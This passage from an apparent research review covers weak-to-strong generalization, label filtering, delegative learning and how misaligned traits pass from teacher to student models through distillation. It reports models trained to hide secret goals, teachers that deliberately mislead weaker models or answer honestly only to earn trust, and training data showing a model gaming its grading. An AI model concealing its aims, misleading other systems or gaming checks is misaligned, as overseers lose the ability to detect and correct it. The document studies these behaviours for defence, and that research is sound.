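Large language models have such knowledge, because they learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone teaches them a particular task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak teacher could bring this knowledge out. They used a small model to stand in for people and a large one to stand in for a future system more capable than people. They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure compares the three results:

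> performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 80%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, then the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the lowest and highest scores, or 67% of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

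Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On language tasks, larger students were also less likely to agree with their teachers' mistakes. But a student could start copying those mistakes if training went on too long, so Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for standing by its own answers:

> loss = (1 − α) × (penalty for departing from the teacher's label) + α × (penalty for departing from the student's own most likely answer)

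Suppose the student predicts "yes" and the teacher's label is "no". With α at zero, training pushes the student's probability of "yes" towards 0%. With α at 0.75, training pushes it towards 75%, so the student keeps its answer. With this loss, a student based on GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks, although its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2. The method assumes that a confident student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. Otherwise, the loss reinforces the student's errors.

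The results were much weaker for reward models, which learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. This is worrying because developers use reward models to teach AI systems what people want. Burns and colleagues also noted that a large model may find human mistakes harder to avoid copying than a small model's mistakes. It has been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may easily learn to predict what a person would say, including the errors.

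These experiments are from 2023, and their models are now far behind the frontier. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) summarises later theoretical work, which suggests that students inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the arrangement of the data lets them correct these. For example, a student can correct a false label on one patient if it represents that patient as similar to many others with true labels, but this doesn't help if the teacher mislabels all the similar patients too.

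### Scoring each label before learning from it

Uzunoğlu and colleagues change which labels the student learns from, rather than how it learns. Their *trust function* estimates the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

The score is computed from the internal state of the teacher, which is again a small language model. The teacher first answers questions from a source dataset with known correct answers. For each answer, the researchers record the state of the teacher's last layer, a list of numbers computed as it produces the final piece of the answer. They then train a small neural network to predict from this state whether the answer was right. Finally, the teacher labels new questions that have no answer key, and the small network scores those labels. This can work because a model's internal state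 often contains signs that an answer is wrong, even when the answer reads as confidently as a correct one.

They tested the method on general knowledge, mathematics and chess. For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and then used it to score the teacher's answers to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. For mathematics, they trained it on one collection of problems and used it to score answers to another. For chess, the training and scoring puzzles both came from the website Lichess. The table gives accuracy in per cent and model sizes in billions of parameters.

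| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | After unfiltered labels | After trusted labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME contest problems, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH problems, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
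| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The Llama student is the clearest case for filtering. Unfiltered labels made it worse than it had been before training, while trusted labels brought it close to the result from correct labels. In other cases the benefit was small, as on the AIME problems, where filtering added only 0.6 points over unfiltered labels. Over all 21 pairings of teacher and student, trusted labels were significantly better than correct ones in five and significantly worse in seven. The other nine showed no clear difference, which doesn't prove that the two kinds of labels were equally good.

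The trust function usually beat simpler ways of choosing labels. With the 13B OLMo2 student, it led to an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 78.4% for the best publicly available reward models, 76.7% for keeping the labels that two teachers agreed on, and 75.1% for keeping the labels that the teacher had given the highest probability. Agreement between teachers filters out independent errors well, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both teachers make.

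Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's starting accuracy, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the teacher's accuracy in 2023. The OLMo2 student scored 73.8% before any training on its teacher's labels. By the 2023 measure, it had already recovered 81% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy reached by training on correct labels. After training on unfiltered labels, it would get 83% by the 2023 measure but only 12% by the newer one. A high score on the 2023 measure can therefore come mostly from the accuracy the student had before training.

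The 14B chess student learned more from a weak teacher than from correct labels. Both versions of the student trained on the same number of puzzles, but the puzzles with correct labels were chosen at random, while the trust function chose easier ones, which might be better for learning. To test this, the researchers trained students on randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty as the trusted set, with the teacher's unfiltered labels. This helped smaller students, but the 14B student did slightly worse than with ordinary unfiltered labels. The researchers also replaced the teacher's moves in the trusted set with the official solutions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%, and a chess engine rated many of the teacher's "wrong" moves as better than the official ones. Most of the gain over ordinary correct labels therefore came from which puzzles the student saw.

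A student can also become the next teacher. Starting from the 0.6B model, the researchers trained a chain of larger and larger chess students, each on trusted labels from the model before it. The 14B model at the end of the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for a 14B model that learned directly from the 0.6B model.

All of this requires some correct answers. In one chess experiment, the trust function ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labelled examples, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000, compared with 50% for guessing. The examples must also resemble the new task in form. A function trained on chess scored only 56% on multiple-choice questions.

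A user also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the main experiments on general knowledge and mathematics, the researchers set this number with the help of the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. They suggest using a small labelled sample from the new task instead. For each possible cutoff, the user measures the share of false labels above it and adds a safety margin for chance:

> upper bound on the share of false labels = observed share + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

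Here n is the number of sample labels above the cutoff, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With 3,000 labelled puzzles, δ at 10% and a target of at most 10% false labels, this rule kept about 16% of the pool. Roughly 470 sample puzzles lay above the cutoff, so the margin was about five percentage points. The bound holds only for a single cutoff fixed in advance, but the rule tried thousands. After correcting for this, the best bound was about 15%, which misses the target, although the actual share of false labels on separate puzzles stayed below 10%.

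These experiments rely on reading the teacher's last layer, which is impossible with a human teacher, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. The teachers in the experiments were also trying to answer correctly. A misaligned teacher may know the right answer and give another one, and a function trained on honest mistakes may not detect this. If the teacher answers all the source questions honestly and lies only on the new ones, the training data will contain no lies.

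### Reading the teacher's choices

A learner can also learn more by thinking about why the teacher chose a particular example. Suppose the trainee nurse knows that her teacher can pick from patients with risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and it shows her that the patient at 0.4 didn't need a referral. From the label alone, she learns only that the threshold is above 0.4, so she might guess 0.7, the middle of the remaining range. But if the teacher is helpful, it would have shown her the highest-scoring patient who didn't need a referral, so she can conclude that the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.5.

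This works only if she is right about how the teacher picked the patient. If it picked at random and the true threshold is 0.85, her guess of 0.45 is off by 0.40, while the simple guess of 0.7 is off by 0.15.

Yuan and colleagues built a teacher-aware learner that reasons this way and tested it on tasks that included classifying photographs and simplifying equations. At each step, the teacher picked one example from a random batch of 20. An ordinary learner used only the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner also compared it with the ones the teacher rejected, and adjusted its model so that the teacher's choice made more sense. It learned much faster, even when it could see only one of the rejected examples.

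The teacher-aware learner also learned faster from people. Twenty university students taught both kinds of learner which squares on a small map were good or bad, by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did better on every measure, though not as well as with a machine teacher, whose choices fitted the learner's assumptions more closely. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the people with a teacher that chose at random, the advantage disappeared and the results varied much more from run to run, because the learner treated random choices as informative.

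They also tried an adversarial teacher, which always picked the least helpful example in the batch. An ordinary learner hardly improved, but the teacher-aware learner made steady progress. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds, because all the labels were true and the researchers had set the learner up for an adversarial teacher by reversing the sign of one parameter. They could not have chosen the sign without knowing whether the teacher was helpful or adversarial. In the classification tasks, the learner also had access to the correct labels of the rejected examples, so it could have ignored the teacher's choices and learned from the whole batch.

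Even a helpful teacher can choose examples badly if it sees the material differently from the student. Sucholutsky and colleagues found that such a mismatch could do as much harm as a 40% error rate. Suppose six items stand in a row, the first three in class A and the last three in class B. The teacher shows the student that the second item is an A and the fifth is a B. If the student gives every other item the label of the nearer example, it gets them all right. But if the second and fifth items are swapped in the student's row, the same two true labels lead it to mislabel all four of the others.

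A teacher can avoid this by working out how its student sees the items, but this is harder with a whole class. In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues had teachers choose the examples that would work best on average for their students. Accuracy was high with one student, dropped quickly as the class grew and then levelled off. Assigning students to teachers by both the teacher's error rate and its match with the student generally worked better than random assignment. For the strongest students in particular, it also worked better than sending everyone to the most accurate teacher.

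These simulated students always copied the label of the nearest example, but real people often didn't. When the classes were arranged in columns, several participants filled the grid with other patterns, as if they didn't expect columns. The results still give a learner a reason to prefer a fairly inaccurate teacher who thinks the way it does, as long as the teacher doesn't choose its mistakes to harm the learner.

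### Choosing which teacher to ask

Developers usually collect ratings from many people and treat the ratings as if they came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that three well-known projects did this even though their raters and researchers disagreed with one another 23% to 37% of the time. They propose a model, the *hidden utility bandit*, in which the learner decides whom to ask and when.

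At each step, the learner either acts or asks. If it acts, it gets an item and earns the item's value, but it can't see what that value is. If it asks, it pays a fee, and a teacher tells it which of two items is better. Teachers differ in their fees and in their accuracy, β:

> probability that the teacher prefers item i to item j = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of i − value of j)))

A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β is almost always right. Mistakes are more common when the two values being compared are close.

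A learner can sometimes learn more from a less accurate teacher. Suppose the learner wants to know how much better one item is than another. A near-perfect teacher prefers the better item almost every time, whether the difference is 1 point or 6. A teacher with β = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 6. The learner can therefore estimate the difference from how often this teacher prefers the worse item, as long as its errors follow the formula.

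In the main test, a program recommended conferences to a student who wanted relevant research papers. It could question three simulated professors, one of whom answered at random. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm treats each question as an action and plans several steps ahead, so it asks only when the answer could change what it does. Over 25 runs on each of 20 versions of the task, it scored higher on average than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When the researchers let it decide when to ask but picked the professor at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

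They also simulated a vaccine trial in which the teachers were three COVID-19 tests: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62. Their algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. A program that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial because it paid for no tests, but it didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

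This model does not cover misaligned teachers, because it assumes that all teachers share the same values and differ only in their fees and how often they make mistakes. A learner that believes an expert has a β of 50 will be practically certain of the expert's answer about two items that differ by a point, so a single lie can reverse the learner's ranking of them. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate a teacher's β from its answers about a pair of items when the learner already knows which is better. A misaligned teacher could answer those questions correctly to get a high β estimate, then lie about other pairs.

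### Learning which actions are safe

In all of these methods, the learner can recover from its early mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies how a learner can avoid *traps*, which are mistakes it can't recover from, with the help of an adviser.

The loss here is *regret*, the difference between what the learner earns and what it would have earned if it had known its environment from the start. A good learner has *sublinear* regret, meaning its average regret per step shrinks towards zero the longer it runs. Kosoy points out that no learner can guarantee this if its environment may contain traps. Existing guarantees mostly assume either that no mistake is fatal or that the learner is allowed to make many fatal mistakes during training.

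Suppose a system runs a factory and chooses one of three actions each day. It knows that the first is safe and earns half a point. One of the other two earns a full point, and the other destroys the factory, so the system earns nothing from then on. The system doesn't know which is which. If it always takes the first action, it loses half a point a day compared with the best choice. If it picks one of the others at random and sticks with it, it has an even chance of earning one point a day or nothing, so it also loses half a point a day on average. Neither daily loss shrinks over time.

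Now suppose the system can hand the decision to a human adviser and watch what she does. Kosoy's guarantee relies on two assumptions about her:

- She never takes an action that reduces what the system can achieve in the long run.
- She takes the best action at least some minimum share of the time.

The adviser doesn't have to be good at the job. Suppose she takes the best action on 10% of days and the safe half-point action on the rest, so she earns an average of 0.55 points a day on her own. The system lets her decide until she takes one of the two unknown actions. Her choice shows that this action isn't the trap, so the system takes it every day from then on. It waits ten days on average and loses about 4.5 points in total, however long the factory runs. Over 1,000 days, it earns about 995 points, compared with 550 for the adviser alone.

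Kosoy proves a regret bound for a more general case, where the environment is one of finitely many possibilities, each with finitely many states and actions. The learner tracks which environments are still possible, picks one at random, weighted by probability, and plans for it. It defers to the teacher when an action might be a trap. The learner's settings depend on how much weight to give the future, so it has to know this in advance.

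The assumptions about the adviser have become weaker over time. In the first version, only the adviser knew what the system was supposed to achieve. That version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required the best action to be the one she was most likely to take. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped that requirement but required that the system could see its own rewards.

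The first of the remaining assumptions is still demanding. If a disaster may strike on any day until someone prevents it, each day of delay reduces what the system can expect to achieve, so an adviser who meets the assumption must start on the best prevention at once. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a variant in which the system can prevent catastrophes that its adviser couldn't have prevented alone. It also reports that, under certain assumptions, the method keeps anyone, including the adviser, from tampering with the system's rewards or the advice it receives.

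The guarantee doesn't cover a misaligned adviser. If she takes the destructive action once while the system is observing her, the factory is gone. If she always takes the half-point action, the system never learns that a better one exists. Averaging her choices wouldn't help, because one mistake is enough to fall into a trap.

An honest adviser may also fail to recognise a trap. To avoid every trap, she would have to understand the long-term effects of each action she might take, which becomes harder as the system's work moves beyond what people understand. One reply defines both assumptions by what the adviser believes instead of what is true. The system would then do as well as possible given her beliefs, so from her point of view, building it would be the best thing she could do. But if she wrongly believes that the destructive action is safe, the system may learn that mistake from her.

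## Whether a teacher's misalignment passes to its student

Suppose a hospital wants a cheaper copy of the referral system that favours one insurer's patients for a fee. It trains a smaller model on the system's answers to ordinary medical questions, after deleting every answer that mentions referrals or insurers. The copy may learn the teacher's medical skill without its aims. But if it still favours the insurer's patients, screening the answers didn't protect the hospital, which needs to know something about the teacher itself.

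The view that a learner can generalise past its teacher's faults depends on the teacher's misalignment not passing to the student. If it does pass, that would be a reason to test students after training or to limit which teachers may train them.

### Misleading a student without changing it

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports an early experiment that measured how far a misaligned teacher model could mislead a weaker model while the two worked together. The teacher explained yes-or-no questions, which the weaker model then answered. The weaker model got 58.5% right on its own, 63.0% when the teacher explained every question, and 71.3% when the teacher explained only the 40% of questions where it predicted an explanation would help most.

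Saha and colleagues then reversed this ranking, so the teacher explained the questions where it predicted its explanation would help least or do the most harm.

| Share of questions explained | Accuracy, questions picked at random | Accuracy, questions picked to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 50.8% |
| 80% | 64.3% | 53.4% |
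| 100% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

At 60%, the weaker model did about as well as chance. The teacher gave its ordinary explanations, so the damage came from where it chose to give them. The damage almost disappeared when the teacher had to explain everything.

False explanations did much less harm. The researchers gave the teacher examples of false explanations to imitate. One example, answering whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, claimed that strawberries grow high up on a tree. When the teacher explained 60% of the questions, this lowered the weaker model's accuracy from 71.2% to 68.7%, which is still ten points higher than its accuracy alone. The comparison makes false explanations look somewhat less harmful than they are, because this teacher still chose the questions where it expected to help.

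These models are very old, and the weaker one only read the teacher's explanations in its prompt. It was a user of those explanations rather than a student, so it would have gone back to 58.5% without the teacher. A student keeps whatever it picks up through distillation.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and then train a student on the teacher's replies to unrelated requests. When asked about the subject of the trait, the student often shows the teacher's preference.

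In the best-known version, each prompt contains a few numbers of up to three digits and a request for about ten more. The reply is only a list of numbers, so someone reading all the training data would find nothing about cats. Cloud and colleagues also reported that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written-out reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

A student could come to prefer an animal for reasons unrelated to its teacher, since many models have favourites and training on thousands of number lists may itself disturb a model. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They trained a second student on the same kind of data from a teacher without the trait, and counted only the difference between the two students.

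In one experiment, a system prompt made the teacher evil. The students trained on restricted, off-topic data from it and then answered 300 test prompts. Three AI judges rated 2.0% of the control student's replies unsafe. The rate was 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 examples, 23.0% for 20,000 and 33.7% for 40,000. Five people who didn't know which student had written which reply gave similar ratings, from 3.3% for the control to 38.0%. Asked for a way to make a quick buck, the control student suggested selling unused items online, and the student with the most training suggested an online scam.

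Cloud and colleagues found that transfer mostly failed when the teacher and the student came from different model families. It worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models with a common starting point and different later training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a love of cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, in a meaningless pattern that depends on the network's random starting values. On this account, training on the pattern can give the trait to a student with the same starting values, but will have some other effect, or none, on a student with different ones. This would also explain why the signal disappeared when researchers shuffled the numbers within each reply.

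*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's internal activity accounted for most of the trait's transfer to the student. When the researchers removed this direction while a teacher with the trait wrote the numbers used to train its student, the student picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the direction to a model that had no instruction about the trait, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the trait.

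### Why a common starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and its core is short. The student and the teacher start as the same network. The teacher then makes a small update to its parameters, Δ, which gives it the trait. On any input, the update shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student now takes one small training step, at rate η, that brings its own outputs on that input closer to the teacher's. Working out the step by gradient descent, the standard training method, gives:

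> student's step = η × Jᵀ(JΔ)
>
> inner product of the student's step and Δ = η × |JΔ|², which is never negative

Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The inner product of two updates is positive when they point partly the same way and negative when they point partly in opposite directions. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's update, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's update lowered one of the teacher's losses, such as the number of fees it missed, then to a first approximation the student's step won't raise that loss.

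A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates the extent of this guarantee. Suppose b controls how strongly the model favours the insurer's patients, a controls something harmless, and the model's output on requests for numbers is 3a + b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. The teacher's update changes its b to 1, so its output becomes 1. One training step towards that output, at a learning rate of 0.1, moves the student's a to 0.3 and its b to 0.1. The student's output on these requests now matches the teacher's exactly, and it has acquired a tenth of the teacher's trait.

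A student from another family may use its parameters differently. If its output is 3a − b, the same training step moves b to −0.1, which makes the student slightly less inclined to favour the insurer's patients.

More varied data can force the student closer to the teacher. Suppose the original student and the teacher both output a + 2b on a second kind of request. The teacher's outputs are now 1 and 2, and the only parameters that match both are a = 0 and b = 1, so a student that imitates the teacher on both kinds of request gets the whole trait. Language models may need many examples for a different reason. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the difficulty to noise, rather than to a small set of examples holding too little information about the trait. A student that sees the teacher's exact probabilities can recover the direction of the teacher's update. When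 a student sees only sampled words, the sampling leaves a small error that repeated training steps amplify.

The theorem has several limits. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers the student's first update and doesn't guarantee that later ones stay aligned with the teacher's. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs directly. In most experiments with language models, the student sees only words sampled from the teacher's probabilities, which adds noise, and the researchers delete some of the replies, which changes what the student is imitating. The bound is also weak because an inner product of zero satisfies it. Someone who knew only the theorem could reasonably have predicted that number lists would teach a student nothing about cats.

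Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first training step. They used a small network for reading handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned to read digits in the usual way. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher, but it saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. Over 100 runs, the student still read an average of 55.3% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

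The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps. The angle between the two directions averaged about 89.6 degrees, where 90 would mean they were unrelated. This small shared component still caused the result. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before.

They could do this only because they knew which skill they wanted to block and had labelled digits to compute its direction. A hospital that doesn't know its teacher's goals can't do the same. They also tried a published defence that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, then gradually loosens that constraint. Accuracy was still 49.0%, because the transfer sped up again as the constraint loosened.

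Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show in a one-step calculation that the number of extra outputs limits how many separate features of the teacher's knowledge can reach the student. They also explain that random noise works better than real pictures here because it activates every part of the network a little, so it reveals changes that pictures of one particular kind would miss.

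### The teacher matters more than the text

When a student trains on text its teacher wrote, it is hard to tell whether what it learns comes from the text or the teacher. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these two influences in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made teachers misaligned by training them on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher and trained on harmless requests covering 29 subjects.

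The experiment compared three ways of training the student. In the first, the student imitates replies that the teacher wrote, after a filter has removed any that look harmful. In the second, the student is also trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. In the third, the student writes the replies itself, and the teacher only provides the probability of each word. The table gives the percentage of replies to test questions that were misaligned but coherent, for students based on Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the original model.

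| Requests used in training | Teacher's replies only | Teacher's full probabilities | Student's replies, rated by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Maths problems | 25.6% | 31.8% | 24.5% |

Students trained on general requests acquired between 66% and 85% of the difference between the original model and the teacher. Those trained on maths problems acquired between 23% and 33%, even though they trained on about six times as many examples. The teacher has few choices in how it writes a maths solution, so the solution may reveal less about its other tendencies.

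The third way of training is the most surprising case, because the student never read any text its teacher had written. The student occasionally wrote bad replies itself, but these don't explain the result. Students became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues deleted the bad replies before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of all replies.

The next experiment used text from one misaligned model and probabilities from another. One model had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and the other to write harmful summaries about sport. The students were based on Qwen3-14B, and the last column is an average over four kinds of test question.

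| Model that supplied the probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Misaligned replies from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

Changing who wrote the text hardly mattered, but changing the model that supplied the probabilities made a difference of 35 points or more. Even harmless text could pass on misalignment. Students trained on official solutions to maths problems, with a misaligned teacher's probabilities attached, gave misaligned replies 21.8% of the time. An aligned teacher could also repair a misaligned student, even when the text was the kind of harmful answer that had caused the misalignment.

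The hospital's filter would therefore do little if the hospital trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, because the filter only sees text. If the hospital trained on text alone, less misalignment would pass to the student, but 57.6% is still far above 6.7%.

Aligned teachers brought misaligned students almost all the way back to the original model's behaviour, whereas misaligned teachers moved students only part of the way towards misalignment. Askin and colleagues suspect this is because the original models had extensive safety training. If so, a student without such training might be easier to misalign.

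### More data, and cleaner data

Dong and colleagues found that more training data makes a student more likely to pick up traits that its teacher shows consistently, whereas developers usually expect more data to average out a teacher's oddities. They gave each teacher a preference for one of 16 animals, trained students on number lists, and checked whether each student's preference for its teacher's animal grew more than its preference for any other. This happened for 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

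When trained on little data, students often moved towards a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. For example, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. A developer who ran a small trial might see this inexact shift, or no change, and conclude that the data was harmless.

Dong and colleagues kept the total amount of training at 60,000 examples and varied how many were distinct rather than repeated. The trait was stronger in the student when more of the examples were distinct, as the theorem's two-parameter model would suggest.

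Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. A teacher with extra training in school mathematics wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists got better at mathematics problems. Students trained on shuffled lists improved less. The hidden channel can therefore carry both good and bad traits, and a developer who blocks it completely may also lose something useful.

Adding harmless data doesn't reliably dilute a trait either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a trait tied to a cue. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for requests that mentioned a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. A second student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, which the same model wrote for other users without the instruction. This student answered in German 72.0%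 of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because a student that trained for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists still never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists supply a contrast. In the first dataset, the name and the number task always appear together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. The student tends to link German to the task, which doesn't come up in conversation. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only difference.

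The effect also occurs without any hidden signal. In one experiment, the training examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a prompt that asked it to. Training on these examples alone left the rate of broadly misaligned replies at 6.7%, about the same as before. Training on a mix of these and clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% when the same prompt was present, but left it unchanged under a normal prompt.

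A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a student on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. The clean data made the trait both stronger and more selective, so the developer has to train the student on the whole mixture and then test it on inputs that share whatever feature made the suspicious batch distinctive. Choosing those inputs is hard for a developer who doesn't know which feature matters.

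### Using distillation to expose a teacher or to borrow its skill

If a teacher's misalignment can pass to a student, a developer might learn about the teacher by studying the student. Westover, whose theorem concerned copies with a single catastrophic flaw, has since worked on this idea with Prasanna and Tay. Their 2026 paper, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, starts from an argument they call the Distillation Double Bind.

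Suppose a developer trains a weaker, trusted model on the outputs of a more capable model it doesn't trust. If the teacher's misalignment passes to the student, the student may be worse at concealing it, which would give the developer evidence about the teacher. Otherwise, the student becomes more capable and remains trustworthy. This approach fails only if the student acquires both the misalignment and enough ability to conceal it.

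Prasanna and colleagues say plainly that they don't test this either-or claim. They test each half separately, with different teachers and different traits.

For the first half, the researchers used 14 teachers that others had built from Llama-3.3-70B. Each teacher has a hidden trait, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and has been trained not to admit it. The students started as ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and learned from the teachers' replies to general chat requests. The researchers then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other AI assistants, under three prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees.

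| Prompt | Teachers that disclosed the trait | Students that disclosed the trait (peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4% | 16% |
| Asks for honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | 22% | 65% |

These rates are averages over the 14 traits. The researchers tested each student at many points in its training and took the highest rate, but measured each teacher only once. This favours the students, though the researchers report that the result holds under other ways of counting. For some traits, disclosure rose and then fell during training. The researchers think the student first learned the trait and later learned to hide it.

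A student could also invent a trait when pressed to name one. To check, the researchers trained a student on a teacher with no hidden trait and scored its answers against all 14 traits. It appeared to disclose 12 of them at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two the rate was 16.5%, mostly because the direct prompt led the student to make up a goal that happened to be similar. In another check, a separate model that hadn't been told the traits read three answers and guessed the hidden trait. It got at least the topic right in 78% of cases for students and 38% for teachers.

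Most of this transfer seems to have been subliminal. Deleting every training reply that showed the trait didn't significantly change how often students disclosed it. One of the 14 models becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Its student was trained only on single replies, which couldn't show this trait, but the student still disclosed it in more than 80% of its answers to the direct prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

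The gains depended heavily on the student model. Llama-3.1-70B, which had the same early training as the teachers but different later training, reached 63%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached only 18%, less than the teachers' 22%. Prasanna and colleagues now recommend using an earlier version of the untrusted model itself as the student. They accept that this proposal is weaker than the original, which needed only an unrelated, less capable model.

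The method also did badly with a second set of teachers, trained for secrecy in a different way. These teachers disclosed their traits 0.3% of the time, and their students did so 7% of the time. The secrecy may have passed to the students along with the trait, or the training may have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own traits, leaving the students nothing to disclose. The researchers favour the second explanation because a method for reading the models' internal states rarely found the trait in these teachers.

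For the second half of the argument, the researchers used competition mathematics as the skill and a love of owls, wolves or elephants as the unwanted trait. The teacher was a Qwen3 model and the student was Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the student on 40% maths solutions and 60% general chat, after removing every reply that mentioned the animal or anything related to it. They included chat because maths alone passed on too little of the preference to study, which agrees with what Askin and colleagues found about maths problems.

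| Change to the training | Student names the animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (16,000 different examples, each used once) | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 different examples, each used 16 times | 2% | about the same |
| Student rewords the requests | 22% | 78% |
| Student rewords the teacher's answers in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Student rewords each of the teacher's answers whole | 5% | 53% |

Two changes kept the skill and removed most of the preference. The first was to repeat a small set of examples. This fits the finding that a trait passes to the student only through many different examples, while a student can apparently learn a good deal of mathematics from a thousand worked solutions. The second, *inoculation prompting*, trains the student with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt after training. The student tends to associate the trait with the prompt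 rather than with its ordinary behaviour.

Inoculation worked only when the prompt was specific. Telling the model that it loved animals in general did much less than naming the right animal. A developer who doesn't know how its teacher is misaligned can't write a prompt that specific. In the experiment on gamed grading in *Homeopathic Learning*, the misaligned behaviour also came back under this sort of prompt.

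The two halves are hard to combine. The first works best when the student is close to the teacher, because hidden traits then pass more easily, but the second needs as little as possible to pass. A student may also gain neither the misalignment nor the skill, leaving the developer with no new knowledge of the teacher and no better model. When a student discloses nothing, the developer must still determine whether the teacher had nothing to disclose or the transfer failed, as it mostly did with the 8-billion-parameter student. Prasanna and colleagues add that a teacher able to control the hidden signal in its outputs could defeat either half.

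### How far these traits stand in for misalignment

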